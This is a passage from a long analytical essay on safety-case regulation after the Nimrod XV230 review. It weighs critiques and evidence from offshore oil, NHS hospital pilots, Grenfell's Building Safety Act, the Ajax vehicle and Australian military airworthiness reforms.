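The critics attribute the failure to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Hobbs (2015) wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Wilkinson accepted that Leveson had made important points about confirmation bias.

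Some engineers think "confirmation bias" is the wrong name for the problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a thread on a system safety mailing list, one contributor restated Leveson's concern as the claim that people working under a safety case regime are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe than people who have to apply specific protective measures and tick them off. He allowed that this might be true of the American oil industry, but did not think that confirmation bias, in its original meaning, explained it. He also noted that a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is badly flawed. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, admitted in the same thread to having set out to argue that the system was safe, and asked whether that alone is a bias.

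Nimrod need not be evidence against regulating by safety case. The writer of a safety case argues for one side, as a barrister does, and courts cope with this because somebody else argues the other side and a judge decides. This kind of advocacy becomes dangerous when nobody opposes the advocate or when the advocate is also the judge. The Nimrod project team was close to that position, because it wrote the third phase of the safety case, graded the fatal hazard and signed off the result.

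The theory fits only some of the facts. Confirmation bias would explain why people who thought the Nimrod "safe anyway" accepted that its fire protection existed and graded an explosion as improbable. It does not explain why BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, since somebody eager to confirm that the aircraft was safe would have closed them, or why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read. Those failures look more like neglect and commercial convenience. The belief that the aircraft was safe came from three decades of flying and was older than the safety case, so an engineer who held it could have filled in a checklist just as carelessly.

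Wilkinson's remedy for confirmation bias is rigorous scrutiny by a regulator, which he said the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise for precisely that reason. He thought that Leveson had neglected the regulator's role. He called Nimrod "a seriously flawed safety case model", and it lacked the kind of regulator he had in mind, so it is not evidence of what happens when one is present. But this defence depends on good regulators, who are expensive and scarce, and a country with too few of them would get safety cases without rigorous scrutiny. Steinzor counted 55 federal inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 63, and predicted that Congress would not pay for many more.

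### Blaming the method for how people use it

Critics can reply that bad execution is too easy an excuse, because a method that people so often use badly is itself partly at fault. Engineers redesign a cockpit switch if pilot after pilot makes the same mistake with it. Cullen's railway witnesses complained about bureaucratic safety cases in 2001, as did Kelly in 2008, Haddon-Cave in 2009 and Fingleton in 2025, in several industries and under different regulators.

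This seems to me the best argument the critics have, and it does not depend on Nimrod alone.

A regulator has to judge a method by how ordinary organisations will use it rather than how Kelly would. But nobody has shown how often people write bad safety cases or whether they carry out the alternatives any better, and this argument depends on both.

Alternatives to the safety case have often been badly executed too. Steinzor quotes Lord Cullen's finding that government inspections of Piper Alpha, the last only weeks before it exploded, were "superficial to the point of being of little use". She also cites BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which discussed the effects on walruses, although none live there, and listed a dead man among the experts to consult. She compares the plan to the generic documents that inspectors found in the North Sea. However, BP wrote it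 under American rules, which did not require a safety case, so it is better evidence that paper safety can occur under any system that asks companies for documents.

### Studies of whether safety cases work

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They work at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed much of the method, so they had reason to prefer a more favourable conclusion. They did not conclude that safety cases are worthless, because most other safety activities also lack good evidence. In their view, the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and if so, where, when and how.

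Habli and colleagues gave most weight to a study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), who reviewed the literature and interviewed people about whether assurance cases work. It produced seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues considered it a valuable start, but noted that the results rest entirely on interviewees' self-reports and on a literature that contains very little systematic empirical work. Nimrod illustrates the problem with self-reports, because an interviewer who asked about its safety case in 2005 would probably have been told it was a success.

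Wilkinson thought Leveson should have quoted more fully from a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. That review has a similar limit, since it covers the perceived benefits and disadvantages of Britain's regime. Vectra found good support for the claim that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, partly because some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions about safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

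*Probative Blindness*, by Rae and colleagues, examines safety work that fails to bring people's beliefs about safety closer to reality. The Nimrod Safety Case is a good example, because four years of work left the MOD as confident as before. The paper uses a series of historical case studies because the researchers thought the phenomenon needed describing before anyone could build a theory of it. Such case studies can show how probative blindness arises, but not how common it is or whether it affects people who write safety cases more than people who run tests or audits.

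Habli and colleagues think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect. At the least, they cost money that could have paid for other safety work, and they give engineers the impression that the effort was worthwhile. The researchers therefore want studies that compare rival explanations of what safety cases do, including unfavourable ones. They sketched a study for aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents an existing software standard requires. It would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better, and then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

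One of their hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for wheel brakes on an ordinary airliner, but would reduce safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis itself. This reflects a common view that novel systems need more argument and evidence than familiar ones. Nimrod fits this view poorly, because people's familiarity with the aircraft persuaded them it was safe.

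Such a study would be expensive, and few managers would agree to do the same safety work twice to allow a comparison. Habli and colleagues also list the shortage of published safety cases among the obstacles to research. This unintentionally supports Steinzor, who objected that only company managers, consultants, officials and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative may see a complete British offshore safety case. Such secrecy excludes people who might notice that a document does not match the rig, as well as researchers who might find out whether the system works.

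### The record in the North Sea

Oil and gas should offer a better test than one aircraft, because Britain changed its system after Piper Alpha and the United States did not. Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, "such as offshore oil exploration and production", had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support her claim. But the figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced. Both acknowledged that the influence of safety cases is hard to separate from other factors.

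Steinzor compared figures that drilling contractors reported to their trade association. Rates are per 200,000 hours worked, and hours and deaths are totals for the three years.

| Drilling contractors, 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Lost-time incident rate, 2007 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Lost-time incident rate, 2008 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
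| Lost-time incident rate, 2009 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Workers in European waters lost time to injury more often than those in US waters but died less often. Both differences are weak evidence. Even if the true death rates were equal, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of five or more of the six deaths occurring in US waters. The figures are also voluntarily reported and unaudited, and "European waters" covers more than the British sector. Steinzor and Wilkinson agree that minor injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, since a slip on an oily deck reveals little about how well gas is controlled.

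Her better evidence comes from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The HSE inspected 100 offshore installations under its Key Programme 3 and reported in 2007 that the physical plant was in a "poor" state at more than half of them. Systems that should seal the crew's refuge against smoke and gas failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Managers relied too much on theoretical risk assessments to compensate for decaying equipment, and some used identical performance standards for installations with different systems. The Nimrod case was similar, in that the documents described a better aircraft than the one in use. The HSE's findings are stronger evidence than Nimrod that paper safety is widespread under a safety case regime, because they cover 100 installations rather than a single accident.

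Its implications for the regime are less clear. John Paterson, a lawyer at the University of Aberdeen, answered Steinzor at the same symposium. In *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (2011), he accepted that such findings call into question whether the regime is completely effective, but considered it basically sound and in need of improvement. He based this on Britain's earlier experience with detailed rules, which it decided to write after the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965 and killed 13 people. Britain passed the necessary Act in 1971 but did not finish the regulations until 1980. Those on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest platforms were already producing oil. Paterson thought a government could not realistically hope to keep pace with the industry's technology this way. Still, he thought the United States might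 have good reasons not to copy the British system wholesale.

Some of Steinzor's other objections are about how much safety British law requires. She cites a maximum tolerable risk of death of one in 1,000 a year for a worker, and says companies need spend no more than £1 million, about $1.58 million at the time, to save a life. She compares this with the $8.8 million the US Environmental Protection Agency had used. The one-in-1,000 figure is an upper limit, and the ALARP test requires companies to go below it where they reasonably can. By her own description, HSE's guidance also generally multiplies the value of a life by six, giving £6 million, or about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure. In any case, a country could require safety cases and set a stricter limit.

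### What Haddon-Cave told the oil industry

On 19 June 2013 Haddon-Cave spoke in Aberdeen at Piper 25, a conference marking 25 years since the Piper Alpha disaster. Lord Cullen was in the audience. Nimrods had circled over the platform on the day it burned, helping to coordinate the rescue.

Critics who cite Nimrod in favour of a rule-based system get little support from Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident. He did not advise the industry to give up safety cases. He said that the regime had "lost its way in certain environments", and that his proposal to rename safety cases was for the military. He was at least as critical of detailed rules. He named complexity, consensus and compliance with long-winded regulations as three "comfort blankets" that can hide danger. He also quoted Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer who believed that people feel less personal responsibility as rules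 multiply.

He did offer the industry two warnings that fit HSE's findings. The first was that many rigs were past their original retirement dates, which he called "something of a time-bomb". The second was that companies that outsource work must remain an "intelligent customer", able to understand and question what they buy. His remedy for false assumptions was a "questioning culture", in which people ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" This is similar to the challenge Wilkinson expected from regulators, but it starts inside the company.

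### The American decision

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a safety case with each new application for an offshore drilling lease, but Congress did not enact it. Hopkins reports in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the presidential commission on the disaster then recommended an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea".

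Steinzor objected that the British system demanded too little of companies, whereas Ken Arnold, an adviser to an engineering firm, told a Houston conference in September 2010 that the American industry did not need another level of analysis and documentation. Steinzor also asked why BP, after years of working with safety cases in the North Sea, had not brought better habits to the Gulf. This is a fair objection to the claim that safety cases transform a company's culture, but it does not show how well they work on rigs that have them, because American rules did not require them in the Gulf.

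Regulators chose a different course. In October 2010, before the commission had reported, they published a rule requiring offshore operators to have safety and environmental management systems (SEMS), so the rule was not a reply to the commission's recommendation. Ships and Oil's *SEMS and the Safety Case* reports that by 2013 all operators in US waters had to conform to SEMS rules, and suggests that these might be more onerous and less effective than safety cases.

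Both sides cited Nimrod during these years. The MIT text used it as a warning. *Debunking safety cases*, by Risktec, a consultancy with an interest in the method, presented it as exposing misconceptions that survived in the British military. Wilkinson, who was then advising the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) on its Deepwater Horizon investigation, argued that Leveson had relied on Nimrod too heavily, and the CSB published his paper on its website. None of these citations connects Nimrod with the choice of SEMS. The CSB also investigated a fire in August 2012 at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Wilkinson's paper, which he revised in March 2014, deals with offshore oil and does not mention the Richmond fire.

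## Ownership and responsibility in healthcare, high-rise buildings and later UK inquiries

Haddon-Cave wanted to change who writes safety cases and who is responsible for them. This is fairly straightforward in an air force, where operators, maintainers and commanders belong to one organisation, but harder in a hospital, where a patient passes through several departments, or in a block of flats, where the owner, the managing agent and the residents may never meet. Healthcare offers the best evidence on whether this change works outside defence, because hospital staff have written safety cases for their own work and researchers have studied the results.

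### What ownership means

In the review's sense, people own a safety case if they run the system, help to write the case, know what it contains and answer for the risks it describes. Haddon-Cave quoted the word "ownership" from Lord Cullen's report on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector had told Cullen that managers failed to get safety messages through to all levels of staff because they had not involved everybody in the process or written documents that people found accessible and helpful. Senior executives said they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were. Involving operators in writing a safety case therefore improves it and makes them more likely to use it.

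Writing a safety case is only part of owning it. *The Nimrod Review* calls the Nimrod Safety Case "a lamentable job from start to finish", although the MOD's own project team had written part of it. A commander can also be accountable for a risk without having written anything about it.

Legal liability is also different from ownership. A court decides liability after somebody has been harmed, whereas ownership is supposed to make somebody look for the hazard and deal with it earlier. A company may be held liable for a hazard that none of its employees understood, and a technician who fully understands a hazard may bear no liability for it. Liability and ownership can also conflict, because people who fear being held liable have a reason not to record a danger they cannot remove.

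Haddon-Cave's recommendations spread ownership over several bodies, because the regulator would own each risk case but write it with the armed services. The MOD eventually assigned responsibility more narrowly, to duty holders. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* makes each of them responsible for the risk to life in their own area and describes them as "legally accountable individuals". This seems better than Haddon-Cave's version, in which the regulator would have had to audit its own document about risks that other people were running.

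### Why healthcare became interested

The Health Foundation, a British charity, became interested in safety cases because it was concerned about how unreliable ordinary hospital work was. The Clinical Services Journal's *Preventing avoidable harm* (2013) describes a study of seven NHS organisations that the charity published in 2010. Researchers from Imperial College and Warwick Medical School examined, for example, whether doctors had the information they needed to make decisions and whether operating theatres had the right equipment. Between 13% and 19% of care processes did not meet the agreed standard.

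The charity then funded a team led by Warwick Medical School to find out what hospitals could learn from industries that use safety cases. The team reported its findings in the Health Foundation's *Using Safety Cases in Industry and Healthcare* (2012). *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) drew on the same study, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Tim Kelly, whose list of safety case traps Haddon-Cave had recommended, co-wrote the 2016 paper.

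The study covered the car industry, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Between January and March 2011, experts reviewed the literature on each industry using a common template. Two other experts checked each review, and a workshop of people from industry and healthcare discussed the results. The study acknowledged that such quick reviews can miss information and reflect the reviewers' biases. It looked only at fields where safety cases already played an important role, so it can describe how people use safety cases but cannot compare them with alternatives.

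Several of the findings concern ownership. In petrochemicals, a company might hire a consultancy to write a standard report, and its own staff would learn little about the risks at their site. Defence had clear standards and long experience, but safety cases had sometimes become a "paper exercise" because the people affected were not involved. The MOD was also customer, operator, regulator and owner at once, and gave these roles too little support. Britain's privatised railways were a more encouraging example. The company in charge of the track had to review and approve the train operators' safety cases, which may have made separate businesses cooperate more than they otherwise would have.

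Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because writing down the reasoning seemed sensible, without empirical evidence that this improved safety. A review of British rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. Aircraft certification has an excellent record and does not require safety cases. However, a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand suggested that the sector still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, despite poor implementation. This uncertainty is a problem for the NHS because clinicians expect evidence before they adopt a costly treatment and may expect the same of a management method.

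### How the researchers used Nimrod

Sujan and colleagues use Nimrod several times as a warning in their 2016 paper. They cite Haddon-Cave's criticism that bad safety case practices contribute to accidents by encouraging people to tick boxes. They also cite his detailed examination of the ALARP judgements made by the project team, its suppliers and its advisers, which led him to question whether these people understood the principle.

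This second use is more instructive for hospitals. The MOD had a written test for when a risk was low enough, and its staff still misapplied it. The NHS had no comparable test, so a hospital would have had to decide what "acceptably safe" meant before declaring that a service met that standard. Healthcare providers had to keep a register of risks, but did not normally have to show that they had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. Teams that found a hazard decided for themselves whether to tackle it and how far to go, so practice varied greatly from place to place.

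Sujan and colleagues advised healthcare providers to use safety cases mainly to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable, at least in the short term. They added that regulators would need to assure providers that candour about risk would not count against them. The advice is close to Haddon-Cave's argument that a safety case should be about managing risk and should not assume safety, but they based it on the immaturity of risk management in healthcare and did not attribute it to him. Kelly may have been the connection, since he and John McDermid had urged much the same approach before Haddon-Cave endorsed it.

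The warning was less prominent when the charity presented the idea to health managers. In the Health Service Journal, Maxwell and Marciano of the Health Foundation explained the idea through the Piper Alpha disaster, which had led to safety cases. They did not mention the Nimrod accident, which had happened despite a safety case. The Health Foundation's summary of its 2012 report was more balanced. It listed the risks that safety cases become a paper exercise, are removed from everyday practice, or are produced by the wrong people. Haddon-Cave had made all three complaints about military safety cases.

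Human Factors 101's blog post *Nimrod XV230* (2016) takes the comparison further, describing healthcare as a complex system of large organisations and technical specialists, like defence. It uses the parallels to illustrate that Nimrod's organisational lessons apply to almost any industry. This use of the review is rhetorical, because many organisations are large and complex, and the resemblance does not show whether writing a safety case would help a hospital.

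### What the NHS adopted

By 2016 only one British health regulator required safety cases, and only for information technology. The Health and Social Care Information Centre, whose work has since passed to NHS England, made manufacturers and operators of health software submit a "clinical safety case". The rule had roots in defence that predated the Nimrod accident. In 2004 a report for the National Patient Safety Agency found that the NHS's national IT programme had no formal risk assessment and no system for managing clinical safety. Officials then borrowed from industrial standards, including the MOD's Defence Standard 00-56.

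The definition of a safety case in that same standard called for a "compelling" argument that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace it with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The NHS published its two standards for health software in 2013, four years after the review, and based the clinical safety case on the principles of the defence standard. Nothing in this history shows that the NHS also learned from the Nimrod failure.

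The information centre recruited safety engineers from other industries to set up the requirement and train people in it, which dealt with one of the obstacles Sujan and colleagues had identified. They found no published information on whether the clinical safety cases had reduced the risk from health software.

The United States also started narrowly. From 2005 to 2009, its Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients. The agency's 2014 guidance asked manufacturers for an assurance case, but only for these pumps, because the agency had no experience with the method.

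Neither scheme covered ordinary care, such as a nurse giving an infusion or one team handing patients over to another. The 2012 report used infusion as an example, as the Clinical Services Journal explained. The hospital would claim that infusion in a given department was acceptably safe, divide the job into tasks and look for the hazards in each. Nurses would be especially valuable because they use the pumps and know things about the work that nobody has written down. But diagnosis and probably prescribing would fall outside the safety case. The nurses could own the safety case and still depend on people outside it, because a wrong prescription can make even a perfectly performed infusion dangerous.

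### Thirteen safety cases written by hospital staff

The Health Foundation tested the method on ordinary care in a programme called Safer Clinical Systems. Eight hospital sites, seven in England and one in Scotland, took part between 2011 and 2014, and five of them continued with one new site until 2016. At each site, a team from several professions examined a clinical pathway, the series of steps through which a patient receives care. The team then wrote a safety case, mainly for the hospital's executives and board, with no regulator involved.

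A team at the Royal United Hospital in Bath, for example, worked on medication for people with Parkinson's disease, who can fall or become dehydrated if doses are late. It followed the drugs from the patient's home to the hospital and back, looking for points where a dose could be wrong, late or missing. In February 2013, while the sites were still preparing their cases, the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* called the early evidence "encouraging" and said it was time to seize the opportunity.

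The full evaluation, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), was more cautious. It drew on 143 interviews with programme leaders, clinical teams and senior managers, and on the 13 safety cases that the teams submitted. A fourteenth was due, but the site struggled with the programme and did not produce it. Some safety cases left out figures, so some rows in this table cover fewer than 13.

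| Content of the hospital safety cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, without executive summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 |
| Pages in the whole document | 43 | 14–360 |
| Hazards or ways of failing identified | 22 | 5–99 |
| High-risk hazards identified | 7.5 | 4–36 |
| Measures chosen to control the risks | 7 | 2–40 |

Staff wrote the longest safety case without help from consultants, so consultants' fees are not the only cause of excessive length. People also attach everything they have when they are unsure what a safety case should contain. Liberati and colleagues found that the teams were unsure. Despite training and support, the teams still had difficulty years into the programme with drafting safety cases, which engineers with long training do in other industries.

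The teams found hazards, some of which came from poor communication or confusion over who was responsible for a task, and they could often address these. When staff mapped what happened to patients, they learned that their colleagues did things they had not known about, even after years in the same hospital. Much of what the teams found was not in any document, which supports Haddon-Cave's belief that the people who do the work should help to write the safety case.

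But by the usual standard, all 13 safety cases failed. None made an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether the risks were ALARP. One team reported 99 ways its pathway could fail, said reliability was still below an acceptable level and called for a radical redesign. Another told its board that its processes were unsafe.

Compared with the Nimrod Safety Case, this looks more like a success. BAE Systems kept quiet about its unfinished work, whereas some hospital teams used their safety cases to report what they could not fix. A board can learn more from an accurate account of a dangerous service than from false reassurance. Not all of the teams were so open about the remaining risks. Observers noted that staff in one discussion thought of worthwhile changes but did not write some of them down, because they knew they could not make them.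 Even honest and well-informed writers can leave things out of a safety case because they have given up on them.

Many of the serious hazards were beyond the teams' control. The teams could not hire more staff, make incompatible computer systems work together or find places for patients who were ready to leave hospital. They tended instead to use weaker remedies, such as training and new procedures. Some teams hoped that the safety case would persuade senior managers to act.

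Managers, too, were often unable to fix problems that needed money or cooperation from elsewhere in the health system. They also had to decide whether to spend money on a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone or on one that already had. One manager compared this to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Another feared a safety case would produce "a perfect patch" in one part of a hospital while everything around it was terrible. A hospital has hundreds of connected pathways, and several managers doubted anybody would read hundreds of safety cases. Some thought existing risk registers did much the same job.

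These are reasonable objections, and Haddon-Cave's advice does not fully answer them. He was dealing with an aircraft that its commanders could stop flying. A hospital whose safety case shows that it has too few nurses cannot easily stop admitting patients, and the patients might be worse off if it did. So ownership requires authority and money as well as knowledge. If people who know about a hazard are made responsible for the safety case without that authority and money, they will be blamed for a hazard they lack the means to address.

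Liberati and colleagues could not tell whether the programme made patients safer, partly because of problems with the data, and statistical analysis did not support some of the improvements that teams claimed. The study also cannot show what would happen if a regulator required safety cases. Managers might have done more about the hazards if they had needed approval to operate, but staff might also have been less willing to admit that their service was unsafe. The researchers thought the method had promise but advised against wider use, particularly in regulation, until these difficulties had been dealt with.

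### Mid Staffordshire

Maxwell and Marciano had offered safety cases as part of the answer to the scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, where patients had suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2009. They wrote shortly before Robert Francis, a barrister, reported on the trust in February 2013. They argued that hospitals mostly count harm after it has happened, and that a low count may be due to luck.

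Francis's diagnosis was very similar to Haddon-Cave's account of the MOD in the same decade. Francis found that the trust's board had put national targets, financial balance and its bid for foundation status ahead of acceptable care, and had not listened enough to patients and staff. The similarity does not show that he drew on the Nimrod review, because organisations under financial pressure often neglect safety and he had ample evidence from the hospital itself.

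The proposed safety case might not help, because a board that ignores complaints from patients and nurses could ignore it too. The hospital programme suggests that a written account of the hazards makes them harder to overlook, but several managers who received one did not know what to do with it.

### Accountable persons in high-rise buildings

Fire destroyed Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, in June 2017 and killed 72 people. The government asked Judith Hackitt, a chemical engineer, to review building regulations and fire safety. In her final report of May 2018, she recommended that every high-rise residential building have a clearly identified duty holder, who would have to present a safety case to a regulator at regular intervals. Parliament enacted a version of this in the Building Safety Act 2022.

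In England, the Act's rules for occupied buildings cover those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. An "accountable person" is whoever owns the common parts, such as stairs and corridors, or has a legal duty to repair them. A building can have several. The one responsible for its structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, who must register the building and prepare a safety case report. Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, and take all reasonable steps to prevent these events and limit any harm they cause. The safety case report contains these assessments and a brief description of the steps.

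The Act deals well with one part of ownership, since residents and the regulator can find out who has to answer for a building. It is less certain that this person knows the building. Despite the name, an accountable person is often a company or a council. It can pay a consultant to write the report, although it keeps the legal duty, and its directors could sign a document they do not understand, as the MOD's project team did. The government's original Bill would also have required a building safety manager to look after these matters day to day, but ministers dropped that requirement before the Bill became law.

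Residents of high-rise buildings are the nearest equivalent to the flight engineers at RAF Kinloss. They know which fire doors do not close and where people leave bicycles on the stairs. The principal accountable person must have a strategy for involving them in decisions about the building's safety. This is a smaller role than Haddon-Cave wanted for operators, who were to have a major part in writing the safety case. It would be unfair to expect more of residents, because they are not paid or trained for the work.

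Much of this resembles the Nimrod review, but Hackitt had a more direct source in the Health and Safety Executive, which she chaired from 2007 to 2016. During that time it oversaw safety cases for offshore platforms and similar reports for chemical plants. Her recommendations could therefore easily have matched Haddon-Cave's without any influence from the Nimrod review.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the people involved in choosing materials for the outer walls during the tower's refurbishment each thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. The fire engineers never completed their fire safety strategy for the project, and the client did not make sure that they did. The handover of the Nimrod Safety Case went wrong in much the same way. Naming an accountable person should make this kind of failure less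 likely once people live in a building, but during construction many firms still share the work, and each has to know which decisions are its own.

### The Army's Ajax vehicle

Ajax, an armoured vehicle for the British Army, is a harder test of the review's influence, because the MOD had received Haddon-Cave's report and accepted nearly all of his recommendations. During trials, noise and vibration put soldiers at risk of hearing damage and other injuries, and the Army had to suspend the trials. David King, the MOD's director of health and safety, reported in December 2021 that its system for buying equipment did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability, much as Haddon-Cave had said of Nimrod twelve years earlier.

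In June 2023 Clive Sheldon, a barrister, reported on the wider lessons of the Ajax programme. He described poor relations between the organisations involved and warnings that did not reach senior people soon enough. The Army declared the vehicle ready for its first operational use in November 2025, but suspended training with it later that month after about 30 soldiers became ill.

The trouble with Ajax suggests that the ministry was slow to apply the general lesson of the Nimrod reforms to its land vehicles. It does not show that the reforms failed, since most of them applied to aircraft. The soldiers in the trials knew that the vehicle was hurting them, just as the mechanics at Kinloss knew about the fuel leaks, but the people in charge did not act in time in either case.

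Francis, the Grenfell inquiry and the Ajax reviewers each took their own evidence. Their agreement with Haddon-Cave therefore supports his diagnosis more than quoting him would, whether or not they had his report in mind, but it is poor evidence of his influence.

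## Independent regulators in allied defence forces

Haddon-Cave wanted military aircraft regulated independently of the people who fly and pay for them. An allied defence force could copy this more easily than a hospital could copy his ideas about ownership, because its services, ranks and aircraft are much like Britain's. Australia is a good place to look for signs of copying because its forces work closely with Britain's and it reorganised the regulation of military flying seven years after the review. Its officials have published detailed accounts of their reasons, which are mostly Australian or European.

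### Four tests of independence

Defence ministries often call a regulator independent without saying what it is independent of. Four questions make the claim more precise:

1. Who appoints the regulator?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Can it stop an aircraft from flying or a ship from sailing?
4. Does it answer to somebody who needs that aircraft or ship in service?

The Nimrod case is mainly a warning about reporting lines, because the organisation responsible for the fleet's airworthiness was also under orders to cut costs. The four tests do not measure competence, so a regulator could pass them all and still approve a safety case without reading it.

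Haddon-Cave recommended that a single authority regulate all aspects of airworthiness across the three services and the MOD's procurement organisation, and report directly to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010 and moved it into a new Defence Safety Authority in April 2015. According to the MAA's *Formation of Defence Safety Authority (DSA)*, the head of the new authority answers directly to the Secretary of State.

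Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to release aircraft to service, which means authorising the armed forces to use a particular type. The government refused, and this is one of the four recommendations that the Military Aviation Authority lists as rejected. There is a good case for the refusal, because a regulator that had cleared an aircraft for service would later have to judge its own decision.

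### Australia had a regulator before Britain did

The Royal Australian Air Force had its own safety crisis almost two decades before the Nimrod review. It lost six aircraft in 1991 alone, according to the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Focus on Defence Aviation Safety Regulation* (2017). In March 1992 Air Commodore Peter Rusbridge told the service's engineers that "we have lost our way". He complained of sloppy contracts, serious mistakes in calculating metal fatigue, and confusion over who had authority for airworthiness. Haddon-Cave made similar complaints about the MOD in 2009.

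According to *The Cost of Doing Business* (Bardoe, 2022), an official history of Australian military aviation safety, a planning team proposed in July 1993 that engineering work move out to the units that supported each aircraft, with a central regulator to set the rules. Rusbridge disagreed because he thought the air force should follow its existing rules properly before replacing them. The new regulator started work that November under Noel Schmidt and had a full set of technical regulations by late 1998.

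In June 1996 two Army Black Hawk helicopters collided during a night exercise, killing 18 people. Defence then brought flying safety for all three services under one directorate. In 1998 it made Schmidt's organisation responsible for technical regulation across the services, and the Chief of Air Force became the sole airworthiness authority. Australia therefore had a joint technical regulator for military aviation twelve years before Britain set up the MAA.

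Australian military flying became much safer over this period, but people disagree about why. Air Vice-Marshal Robert Treloar gave much of the credit to the airworthiness system and its review boards, in which senior aircrew and engineers examine how each type of aircraft is managed. Captain Daniel Reilly, a naval officer whom Bardoe quotes, said he had investigated the question and thought new aircraft had delivered most of the improvement. Defence replaced its aircraft and its regulations at about the same time, so one cannot separate their effects using accident figures alone.

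### The Defence Aviation Safety Authority

Defence formed Australia's present regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), on 30 September 2016 by merging three separate bodies for technical regulation, operational regulation and flying safety. The idea of a merger came from the inquiry into a Navy Sea King helicopter crash that killed nine people on the Indonesian island of Nias in April 2005. Maintainers had not properly secured a part of the flight controls. The inquiry reported in June 2007, more than two years before Haddon-Cave did.

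The merger did not happen then. The Chief of Air Force believed a combined organisation would work only under an experienced operator of two-star rank, such as an air vice-marshal, and he could not persuade the rest of Defence to create the post.

By 2012 Australia had other reasons to reorganise. Its airworthiness rules were unique, and officials had to translate them each time they bought an aircraft or hired a foreign firm to maintain one. DASA later put the extra cost of running them at up to 30%. Air Marshal Geoff Brown, then Chief of Air Force, complained that the rules required four signatures to fix a landing light on his aircraft, where civil rules required one. A new work safety law, in force from January 2012, also obliged Defence to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test similar to Britain's ALARP. Officials feared that a system so different from everyone else's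 would be hard to defend in court.

Defence considered keeping its own rules, adopting those of Australia's civil regulator, writing new ones based on International Civil Aviation Organization principles, or adopting European military rules. The Air Force Board backed a move to a more modern system in August 2013, according to Bardoe, or September 2013, according to DASA. Defence chose the European rules.

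Bardoe does not mention Nimrod in his account of these decades, and neither does DASA in its 2017 history of the reform. Hood and Marzocca (2020) do mention the review in *A Twenty-five-year Retrospective Analysis of Australia's Previous Defence Aviation Safety Framework*. James Hood led the reform and was DASA's first head, so his account of its causes is especially valuable. He and Marzocca cite the Nimrod review as an example of the accident reviews that often trigger such reforms, but say Australia's reform was different because it began when new aircraft were arriving and safety was arguably high. They attribute the reform to commercialisation, globalisation and the new safety law.

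This citation of the review is evidence against adoption. It simplifies the history a little, since an accident inquiry had proposed the merger, but that accident was Australian.

Some indirect influence is still possible. Between 2011 and 2013 Hood's predecessor, Terry Saunder, set up working groups on aviation safety rules with Britain, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. The MAA was then new, and British officials probably talked about the accident that led to it.

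DASA's reporting line is better evidence that Australia did not set out to copy Haddon-Cave than the lack of any mention of Nimrod. A government trying to copy him would probably have adopted his most distinctive proposal, that the regulator report to somebody outside the armed services. DASA is instead accountable to the Defence Aviation Authority, which is a second title of the Chief of Air Force. This largely continues the arrangement of 1998.

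### Harmonised European rules

The main alternative explanation for reforms that look like a response to Nimrod is the influence of the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, which Australia adopted. European defence ministers agreed in 2008, a year before the review was published, to set up a forum of national military airworthiness authorities under the European Defence Agency. The forum adapted the European Union's civil airworthiness rules for military use, and the military versions are about 95% identical to the civil ones.

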